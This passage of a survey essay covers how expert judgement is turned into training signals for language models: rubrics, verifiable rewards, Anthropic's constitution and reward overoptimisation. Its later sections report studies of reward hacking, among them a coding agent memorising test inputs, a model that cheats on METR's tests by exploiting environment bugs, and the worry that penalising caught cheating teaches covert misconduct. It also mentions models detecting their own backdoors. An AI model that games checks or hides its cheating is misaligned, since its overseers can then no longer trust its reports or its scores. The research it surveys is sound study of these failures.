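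Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who ranked the training replies agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group 77.3 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, reports agreement ranging from about 65 per cent for the least skilled labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85 per cent for the most skilled on the easiest. The researchers on that project agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so careless contractors don't explain all of the disagreement.

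Unlike these people, the graders of GDPval, the test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, had to be specialists in the subject of the prompts. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that pairs of experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. The experts spent more than an hour on each comparison on average, so haste probably doesn't explain their disagreements. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time. Both agreement rates were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. Experts will therefore probably give a less consistent signal as models improve, just when developers need finer distinctions.

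The experts also wrote detailed justifications for their choices. Patwardhan and colleagues used these to work out why models lost, but the headline result counts only who won. Models usually lost because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that involve "extensive tacit knowledge" or depend on talking to other people. Models' good results on GDPval are therefore weak evidence about the kind of work Polanyi had most in mind.

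### Answers that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. Someone writes a problem with its correct answer, or a set of tests that software must pass, and a program scores each attempt 1 or 0. Checking another million attempts takes very little compute. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this works only where there is a right answer to check against. Competent people rarely disagree about such answers, for example that 6 × 9 + 2 is 56.

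A check of the final answer ignores how a model reached it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that adds written criteria to mathematical training to penalise spurious steps, which a correct final answer would otherwise hide. It also describes another experiment in which combining automatic checks with written criteria worked better than either alone.

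Expert judgement is used earlier here, when someone decides whether what will be checked, such as the number 56 in the pupil's next message, is a sign of good tutoring.

### Scoring two tutors' replies

A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. In training, another language model usually checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight. A verifiable reward is the simplest case, with a single criterion checked by a program.

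Suppose someone writes this rubric for replies to the pupil who said 99:

- The reply makes the pupil do some of the work and doesn't give the answer (weight 5).
- It encourages the pupil (weight 3).
- It is no longer than two sentences (weight 2).

Reply X is "What did you do first to get 99?" It meets the first and third criteria but doesn't encourage the pupil, so it scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Reply Y is "Great effort! What do you think the first step is?" It meets all three and scores 1.0. Suppose experienced tutors still prefer X, because the pupil's answer to it would show whether he added first or guessed, whereas Y could follow almost any wrong answer to any sum.

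The rubric's author could add a fourth criterion, weighted 4, that the reply asks about the pupil's own answer. X would then score 11/14, or 0.79, and Y 10/14, or 0.71. But someone would first have to notice that the old rubric ranked the replies in the wrong order and explain why. Digital's engineers supplied XCON's special cases in the same way.

The tutors' replies are invented, but *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes something similar. Three students of Korean language and literature marked 30 essays with a 100-point rubric. The language models' essays scored higher on average for spelling, register and organisation, and in total. Essays by students came top or tied for top on creativity and natural phrasing, but the markers agreed only weakly about these two qualities. A developer who wanted a reliable signal might therefore drop them and lose the part of the rubric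 on which the students' essays did best.

### Rubrics in medicine

OpenAI published HealthBench, the best-known test of this kind, in May 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. A model grades replies against the rubrics. To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met particular criteria. Agreement between two physicians ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, and so did agreement between a physician and the model.

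Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements and, using a different measure, found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. The physicians answered yes 77 per cent of the time. Two people who said yes at random that often would disagree in about 35 per cent of cases, so the physicians agreed modestly more often than chance would predict.

The physicians disagreed even though they were applying the same written criterion to the same reply. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Value-laden wording led to slightly more splits but explained only about 1 per cent of the variation, so more exact wording would probably help little. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the conversation left out something relevant or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was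 uncertain. Even missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation, and most of the variation seems to have come from how a particular physician read a particular case. Polanyi, speaking at Manchester, quoted Kant's point that a rule doesn't settle what falls under it, and this seems to hold for a rubric too.

More recent graders may be closer to experts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several graders' pass-or-fail verdicts with those of science experts, using a score that averages how well a grader identifies passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 74.5 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.3. GPT-4.1 had scored 70.9 on HealthBench, though in a different field. A grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another can still be a worse guide than the experts, because different experts' mistakes partly cancel out,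 while a single grader is likely to repeat its own.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model, not just to test it. One rubric has seven criteria for a reply about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. It requires the reply to calculate the full dose of bicarbonate (40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units), recommend about 150 units over the first four hours, and explain why the first dose should be smaller. In the weighted version of the training, each essential criterion counted for 1.0, each important one for 0.7, each optional one for 0.3 and each pitfall avoided for 0.9. A reply that recommended 500 units instead of about 150 but met every other criterion would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, even though the recommended dose is what the patient would actually receive.

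The team then compared several signals by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on another 1,000:

| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A model's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A model's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
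| Rubrics written by a model, given a reference answer | 35.9% |

Demonstrations did worst here, which is surprising if experts know more than they can tell. However, HealthBench scores answers by rubric, so the models trained on rubrics had been trained for that kind of scoring. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers in both training and testing. A blind comparison by physicians would have been a fairer test of which answers were best.

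The last two rows of the table are more useful for understanding codification. A model given a reference answer wrote rubrics that were about as good for training as those written by people. The reference answer supplied an example of good judgement, and the model put the criteria into words. GPT-4o similarly turned teachers' replies into a guide for novices.

The weights given to the rubric's criteria mattered little, much like the numbers in MYCIN's rules. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, the trained model scored 38.8 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent with the labels. Training also worked better when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating than when a program combined scores for each criterion by formula. Written criteria seem to help most when they remind a judge what to consider and let it decide how much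 each one matters, which is roughly how Polanyi thought maxims work.

### The expert-system interview again

Companies such as Scale AI and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write rubrics and example answers for AI developers. OpenAI hired professionals to write the tasks for GDPval, and required applicants to have at least four years' experience and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. It accepted fewer than 10 per cent of them, and those accepted had 14 years' experience on average. People reviewed each task about five times. This process addresses one of Forsythe's complaints about knowledge engineers, that they often relied on a single specialist. Her other complaint still applies, because these experts describe their work and nobody watches them do it.

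The instructions they receive can sound much like the Stanford group's. *ARISE-RL* (2026) describes a handbook that required six experts in travel planning and academic writing to make each criterion a single, independently verifiable assertion with an explicit condition for passing. MYCIN's team had also hoped for rules that could stand alone, and Clancey's objection about summer clouds applies here too. Encouragement matters more for a pupil who is close to giving up, but a criterion that stands alone gives it the same weight for every pupil.

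Rubric writers have an easier job than MYCIN's developers did, partly because a HealthBench rubric covers one conversation, whereas MYCIN's rules had to work for every patient. The rubric's author has already read the conversation and judged what matters in it, so Dreyfus's regress of situations doesn't arise. But each conversation needs its own rubric, and HealthBench's 5,000 conversations took about 48,000 criteria. Using the same general criteria everywhere would save work, but *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that rubrics written by people for a particular question helped model judges more than coarser ones did. Gunjal and colleagues also got worse results with a fixed list of general criteria.

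The second difference is that rubrics are written in ordinary language. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that with expert systems, someone had to convert what the expert said into formal rules. A rubric can include the question "Is the reply kind?" because the model that applies it has learned from pretraining roughly what people call kind. The rubric's author therefore needs to write down much less, but has to trust the model's understanding of the word. MYCIN's developers had to trust doctors in the same way when the program asked whether an earlier dose was "adequate".

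Lastly, XCON's rules had to produce a correct configuration, whereas a rubric is only used to judge a reply the model has already written. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. But a rubric doesn't help when they can recognise a quality and can't describe it, and this part of the interview has changed least.

Developers increasingly have models write the grading criteria, or rubrics. *RubricRAG* found that models without examples wrote sensible but generic criteria, and did better when they could see rubrics for similar questions. In *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on AI agent safety, a rubric revised by people was generally stricter than the models' versions. The revisions mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague.

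Another option is to infer the criteria from comments experts have already made. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model read reviewers' comments on particular passages and draft a rubric to explain them. The model then used the rubric to predict comments on other passages and revised it where the predictions were wrong. A language model also scored each prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the reviewer's comment. For research proposals, predictions made with the rubric averaged 3.42, compared with 3.00 without a rubric and 3.05 when the model saw three similar past comments instead. For essays, the average was 8.71, compared with 7.98 and 8.39.

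The largest gain was in a cybersecurity task, where the average rose from 1.18 to 7.43. But that task used artificial comments, which Yoshida and colleagues had generated from an existing rubric. The method is evidently good at recovering criteria that someone has already written down. It recovered much less of what reviewers of real proposals based their judgements on, though some of their comments may have been too idiosyncratic for any method to predict.

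Zou and Xu revive the interview. They argue that experts who write alone skip the steps that seem obvious to them, so they pair the expert with a "knowledge engineer" who keeps asking why. In a small test on fiction, they compared 20 pieces of reasoning from such conversations with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Zou and Xu themselves served as the knowledge engineer and the expert. Three language models rated the conversations far higher for naturalness, by 4.80 to 1.30, but rated the solo pieces as more informative. The gap in naturalness is unsurprising, since conversation usually sounds more natural than an essay. The conversations also scored higher for completeness, which matters most for Zou and Xu's argument, but that difference could have been due to chance.

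Experts may also have reasons to hold back. O'Connor compares the new demand for their knowledge to the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who sent managers with stopwatches into American factories in the early 20th century to record what workers knew. Taylor's managers could do this without much cooperation, but Ford needs the active help of the veteran engineers it rehired to train its automated quality systems. O'Connor thinks this gives people with tacit knowledge more bargaining power than they expect. An expert who writes a thin rubric may therefore know more than they chose to share.

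### Principles and Anthropic's constitution

Developers can also write general principles and let a model apply them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises answers according to a short list of principles, then chooses the better of two answers. Its choices replace those of human labellers in training the reward model. People write the principles once, and the resulting number is still a difference between scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat such a constitution as a rubric that stays the same for every question. People who agree on the principles can still disagree about cases. For example, two doctors may both want a reply to be helpful and harmless but disagree about how much to tell a frightened patient.

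In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and explains the reasons for most of what it asks. The company accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but says they often fail in unforeseen situations. Dreyfus had made much the same complaint. The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

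Anthropic also worries about how narrow rules generalise. Its example is a rule that Claude should always suggest professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. A model trained to follow this rule might learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than helping the person. The worry is reasonable, because in one experiment training on insecure code made a model hostile in general.

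The constitution tries to give training a richer target by explaining the reasons for its rules. A judge given the reason for a rule can recognise a case where following it would defeat its purpose, as the experienced teacher did when she counted down from 15 to 9. But outsiders find it harder to check whether a model has followed the document. Yu wanted MYCIN's numbers to be public so that a doctor elsewhere could dispute them, and an appeal to good judgement is much harder to dispute.

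Some of Claude's training doesn't require anyone to grade its answers. Anthropic says that Claude generates training text from the constitution, including material that helps it learn the document's contents. A model can learn from such text by predicting the next word, as in pretraining. Baines and colleagues' experiment with the shipping charter suggests that this kind of training can change how a model generalises, but that a few contrary examples can undo the change.

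Anthropic also has Claude rank possible responses according to the constitution. Shan and Shao note that written critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a single number, and a ranking avoids this problem by leaving out the critique. The model judging two replies can discuss honesty, kindness and the person's interests for several pages before it decides. If the training program uses only the ranking, the adjustment to the weights depends on which reply ranked higher, whatever the reasons.

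## What optimisation does to qualities the signal omits

Experienced tutors would prefer reply X, which asked the pupil how he got 99, to reply Y, which praised him and asked a vaguer question, but the tutoring rubric gave X 0.7 and Y 1.0. One wrong ranking does little harm in a test, but training multiplies its effect by an amount that depends on how strongly the training program optimises for the score.

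### Reward and divergence

Developers usually have the program maximise this quantity:

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, usually a pretrained model that has also trained on example answers, and π is the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. For each reply, we take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the reply's new probability. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this movement.

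*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π with a little calculus:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Each reply *y* has its original probability multiplied by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β. Dividing by the total then makes the probabilities add up to 1. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

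Suppose the original model writes X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. At β = 1, X has a weight of 0.9 × *e*^0.7, or 1.81, and Y has a weight of 0.1 × *e*^1, or 0.27, so Y gets about 13 per cent of the probability. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × *e*^7 and 0.1 × *e*^10, or 987 and 2,203, and Y gets about 69 per cent. At β = 0.05 it gets 98 per cent, and as β approaches zero it gets nearly all.

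At β = 0.1, 69 per cent is the best compromise. The expected reward is 0.907 and the divergence is about 1.0, which gives an objective of about 0.81. A model that always wrote Y would have a reward of 1.0, but its divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3, which would reduce the objective to 0.77. The original model's objective is 0.73.

Suppose that X comes in two versions with the same score. One uses plain words and has a probability of 0.6, and the other uses textbook terms and has a probability of 0.3. The formula multiplies both by the same factor, so the plain version stays twice as likely as the other at any β. Nobody had to put plain words in the rubric, because the model had already learned from people's writing how to talk to children. But at β = 0.1 the combined probability of the two versions falls from 90 to 31 per cent, so the useful question about the pupil's own answer also becomes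 less likely.

Qualities that nobody scored can survive optimisation if the model learned them in pretraining, but stronger optimisation erodes them when they conflict with the score. Targets that measure only a few qualities probably work as well as they do because the pretrained model already has most of what makes a reply good, and the signal only has to correct the model.

In practice, training preserves less variety than the formula suggests. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained systems often settle on a few solutions even when others earn the same reward. In the experiments of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), outputs kept becoming less varied when there was no penalty for divergence.

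### Qualities that compete

In a two-sentence reply, praise competes for space with a question about the pupil's answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this kind of competition in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited, so increasing one attribute requires reducing another. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could still reduce that attribute a little to increase one the objective includes.

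Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. If no amount can fall below zero, the best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and cuts diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

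The proof assumes that the machine optimises without limit and that attributes always compete. Plain words and a good question don't compete, so the result is a warning about the extreme case. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and finds conditions under which even an objective that includes every attribute can lead to catastrophe.

### Overoptimising a reward model

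Charles Goodhart, a British economist, gave his name to the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models at OpenAI. Paying people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. This model picked the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

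They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n*, which samples *n* replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With the tutor's replies, best-of-2 picks Y if either sample is Y, which happens 19 per cent of the time. Best-of-50 picks Y 99.5 per cent of the time.

The gold score rose at first and later fell under both methods, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score fitted the formula *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. This formula peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula is *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*).

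The gold score may have fallen because the proxy was badly wrong about kinds of reply that were rare in the comparisons but that optimisation selects for. Ordinary random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the best possible improvement only with the square root of that logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so by this rough rule it would raise the attainable improvement by about 41 per cent. The rule closely fitted their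 experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, though a model again made the comparisons.

Some newer methods train a language model on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds much the same rise and fall with these methods.

### Exploited rubrics and judges

Reward hacking is scoring well on the training target in ways its designers did not intend. A model trained with a rubric can do this when the judge credits a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, or when the judge makes no mistake but the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures these two cases separately.

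To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The judge's mistakes included passing a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferring a claim the reply never made, and accepting something that was merely on the right topic.

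After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel's models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 per cent depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. The researchers suggest that this is because people can list what a good answer should include but can't list all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. A good doctor notices a rambling answer at once without a list. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the judgements made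 without a rubric came from models that may have biases of their own.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result in medical consultation. Rubric training raised answers' coverage by 5 points, while their appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. The pattern held for models of two sizes and in every repeat of the training.

In ordinary training nobody knows a judge's weaknesses in advance, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted some for *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus to the judge's score for one superficial feature at a time, such as self-praise or a particular format, and trained a small model on each of two sets of tasks. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight cases, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to do so sooner when the feature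 was already correlated with good answers early in training. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Its score rose to 47.4 after training with no planted bonus, but fell to 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The half-point bonus was large, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a judge's natural biases. They still show that a model can find a weakness it wasn't told about, and that its real ability can decline.

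### Exploited automatic checks

Flattery cannot influence automated software tests, but the tests cover only some of what the software should do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests combined those features the way a user would, without adding any requirements.

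Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, and that clearly counts. But an agent that writes features that work separately but not together may just be a poor programmer. In both cases, a developer who relies on the visible tests gets software that passes them but fails in other uses.

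*EvilGenie* (2025), a test designed to catch such behaviour, found it in all three commercial coding agents it examined. The behaviour generally became less common as models solved more of the problems, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks.

Cheating can also spoil the measurement of what a model can do. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. By cheating it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

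| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, and the test doesn't show what caused the cheating. Training on automatic checks is an obvious possible cause, since it rewards a model for tricking a check when it can.

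Someone still had to decide which solutions counted as cheating, even though an automatic check was meant to remove the need for judgement, and that decision changed the result more than twentyfold.

### Remedies and their evidence

In the medical experiment, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger judge more than halved the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points, and in science it cut the fall from 1.65 to 0.31. But even a perfect judge would score Y above X, because it would be following the rubric. Strong judges are also expensive. In one set of experiments, the better judge cost 20 times as much as the one used in training.

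Combining several judges reduces the effect of their individual mistakes, but it doesn't remove mistakes they share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several models to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. This made the reward smoother, but after long training the reward still rose while the share of correct answers fell.

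Another approach is to revise the rubric during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project to train models that write research reports, argues that fixed rubrics don't adapt as the model tries new behaviour. The project keeps adding negative rules against exploits as they appear, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. *CARE* (2026) also argues for updating rubrics during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

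Revision works very well for the tutor's replies. Adding the criterion about the pupil's own answer changed the scores to 0.79 for X and 0.71 for Y. At β = 0.1, Y's share then drops from 69 to about 5 per cent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory also supports revision, since a person who keeps updating the objective can avoid the losses that a fixed objective causes. But someone has to notice what has gone wrong and put it into words, as Digital's engineers did each time XCON made a mistake. When a model is being trained, its mistakes also change in response to the rules.

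Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the existing criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one of them. They tracked training with a weaker judge and a stronger one. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on science questions peaked at 67.5 per cent and fell by 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it fell by 16.4 points. The improvement takes almost no extra work, but about three-quarters of the decline remained, and the method can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

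Stopping training early is simpler still, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the training score doesn't show this because it keeps rising. On medical questions, Yang and colleagues saw the stronger judge's score peak around step 240 and then fall, while the score from the weaker judge used in training climbed to 72 per cent. Regular checks with a stronger judge would show the peak.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a signal that takes fewer resources to obtain. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. This worked in all four main training runs, but it only detects when the model has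 nothing more to learn from the rubric, and by then the answers may have lost some of the qualities the rubric omits.

The penalty β is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, and so to the demonstrations it learned from. The evidence that it helps is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. It made training settle sooner but did not improve the gold score for a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* found that the penalty preserved variety if the starting model was already capable, but somewhat reduced training accuracy. If the starting model is poor, staying close to it also preserves its faults.

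Developers could also penalise a model whenever they catch it cheating, but this may teach it to cheat covertly. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI doesn't train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would push the model to conceal its intentions. METR might worry more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, because that model could be hiding its misconduct.

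### When a thin target is enough

The result of a game of Go contains almost as little information as a target can, but it is enough because the players' goal is to win, as in chess. A program can also apply the rules exactly in any position, however strange, so optimisation can't find a position where the score is wrong.

AlphaGo sometimes gave away points near the end of games it was winning, because a win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by fifty. Human players often care about the margin, and commentators found these moves odd, but under the rules a win by any margin counts the same.

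A program trained on a perfect target can still have weaknesses. In 2022 researchers found a way to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by steering it into a kind of position it handled badly, and an amateur later used the same method. KataGo's reward would have correctly counted those games as losses, so it needed more experience of such positions rather than a target that captured more qualities.

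A mathematical proof can meet similar conditions. If someone writes it in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every step against the rules of logic. The proof covers every case the theorem mentions, whereas software tests try only some inputs. Repeated attempts don't make a false theorem more likely to pass, unless the checker has a bug. People still have to state the theorem correctly, since a system can give a flawless proof of the wrong statement. The proof may also be long, ugly and of no help in understanding why the theorem is true. That doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know that it is true, but it would make the proof a poor choice for a textbook. Whether a target is thick enough therefore depends on what people want the result for.

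When the check is this reliable, keeping the model close to its starting point offers less protection and may do more harm. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a penalty for moving away from the starting point with a method that has the model practise correct solutions it found earlier. On one task, PantryPlan, a strong penalty kept answers varied, and the model did slightly better than with the other method, solving 82.5 per cent of problems in at least one of eight attempts. On another, MathIR, the model solved only 20.7 per cent with an equally strong penalty, against 81.6 per cent with the other method. The model was very small, so these figures may not hold for larger ones. A developer who trusts the check can use a weaker penalty, but one who relies on a rubric for tutoring risks losing more of the original model's useful qualities.

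## Whether trained models can state what they have learned

A doctor who wondered why MYCIN was asking a question could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was working on. This explanation could hardly be wrong, because it came from the same list of rules that MYCIN used to reach its advice. A neural network has no such list. If you ask a language model how it reached an answer, it replies fluently, but it generates that reply by predicting text, as it does all its output. To find out whether the reply is true, you have to compare it with what happened inside the network.

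### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with how it says it does. The model can give the answer without writing out any steps. It uses two routes at once, one that estimates the approximate total and another that finds the exact last digit. If the estimate is between 90 and 99, the total must be 95, because 6 + 9 is 15 and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. Neither route carries a 1, but when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, which includes carrying the 1.

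Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without such help. This seems likely, because nobody had written a description of the network's own method for Claude to imitate.

Polanyi's cyclist can ride but can't explain how. Claude is more like the riders in Doyle's study, most of whom wrongly described how they start a turn. "Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collected similar cases, and its title reverses Polanyi's remark. In one case, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the right, but nearly all denied that its position had influenced them. A wrong explanation may hinder codification more than silence does, because an interviewer who gets a neat answer has little reason to keep asking.

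Some of Claude's explanations are accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, the network represented the intermediate step Claude described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. The calculation may still have happened, because their method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even for short prompts. When the researchers gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint.

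The researchers also told Claude about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude proposed disturbed vision and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Activity associated with pre-eclampsia had appeared inside the network before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed that activity, Claude suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. Its explanation was therefore right about the main step. Doctors often write down their reasoning along with the diagnosis, so a model may learn both to reach a diagnosis and to explain it from the same text.

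### Correct reports of trained behaviour

In early 2025 Jan Betley and others trained models on examples of risky economic choices. The examples never described the choices as risky, but the trained models described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure. Some models could also tell whether they had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, but by default they could not say what the trigger was.

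Later that year Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between flats, loans or holidays according to randomly chosen weights, such as how much natural light should matter relative to quiet surroundings. The trained models could then report the weights fairly accurately, although they had been trained only on the choices. Training them to report weights correctly made their reports more accurate. Goldberg, by contrast, had to infer the psychologists' weights by fitting a formula to their ratings.

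These results are compatible with Claude's mistake about addition. "I take risks" describes what a model tends to do, while "I carried the 1" describes how it reached an answer. People can likewise know that they are impatient without knowing why. The weights are harder to reconcile with the mistake, but a model might estimate them from the choices it would make, without access to the calculation behind those choices.

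The researchers also had to pick behaviours they could describe themselves, or they couldn't have checked the reports. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could report something people have no words for.

### Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense

The philosopher Martin Davies set out a different sense of "tacit knowledge" in 1990, one that doesn't depend on what the knower can say. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in this sense.

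Davies placed it between two other relations that a system can have to a rule. Cyc has explicit knowledge of its rules, because it stores them and looks them up. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to "pointy ears mean a cat" and equally well to "slit pupils mean a cat". A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't store the rule as a statement, but some part of its workings does what the rule describes. Davies gave three conditions:

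- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- Causal systematicity: if several inputs and outputs follow the same pattern of meaning, a single mechanism must be responsible for all of them. One mechanism should produce "Paris" however someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is.
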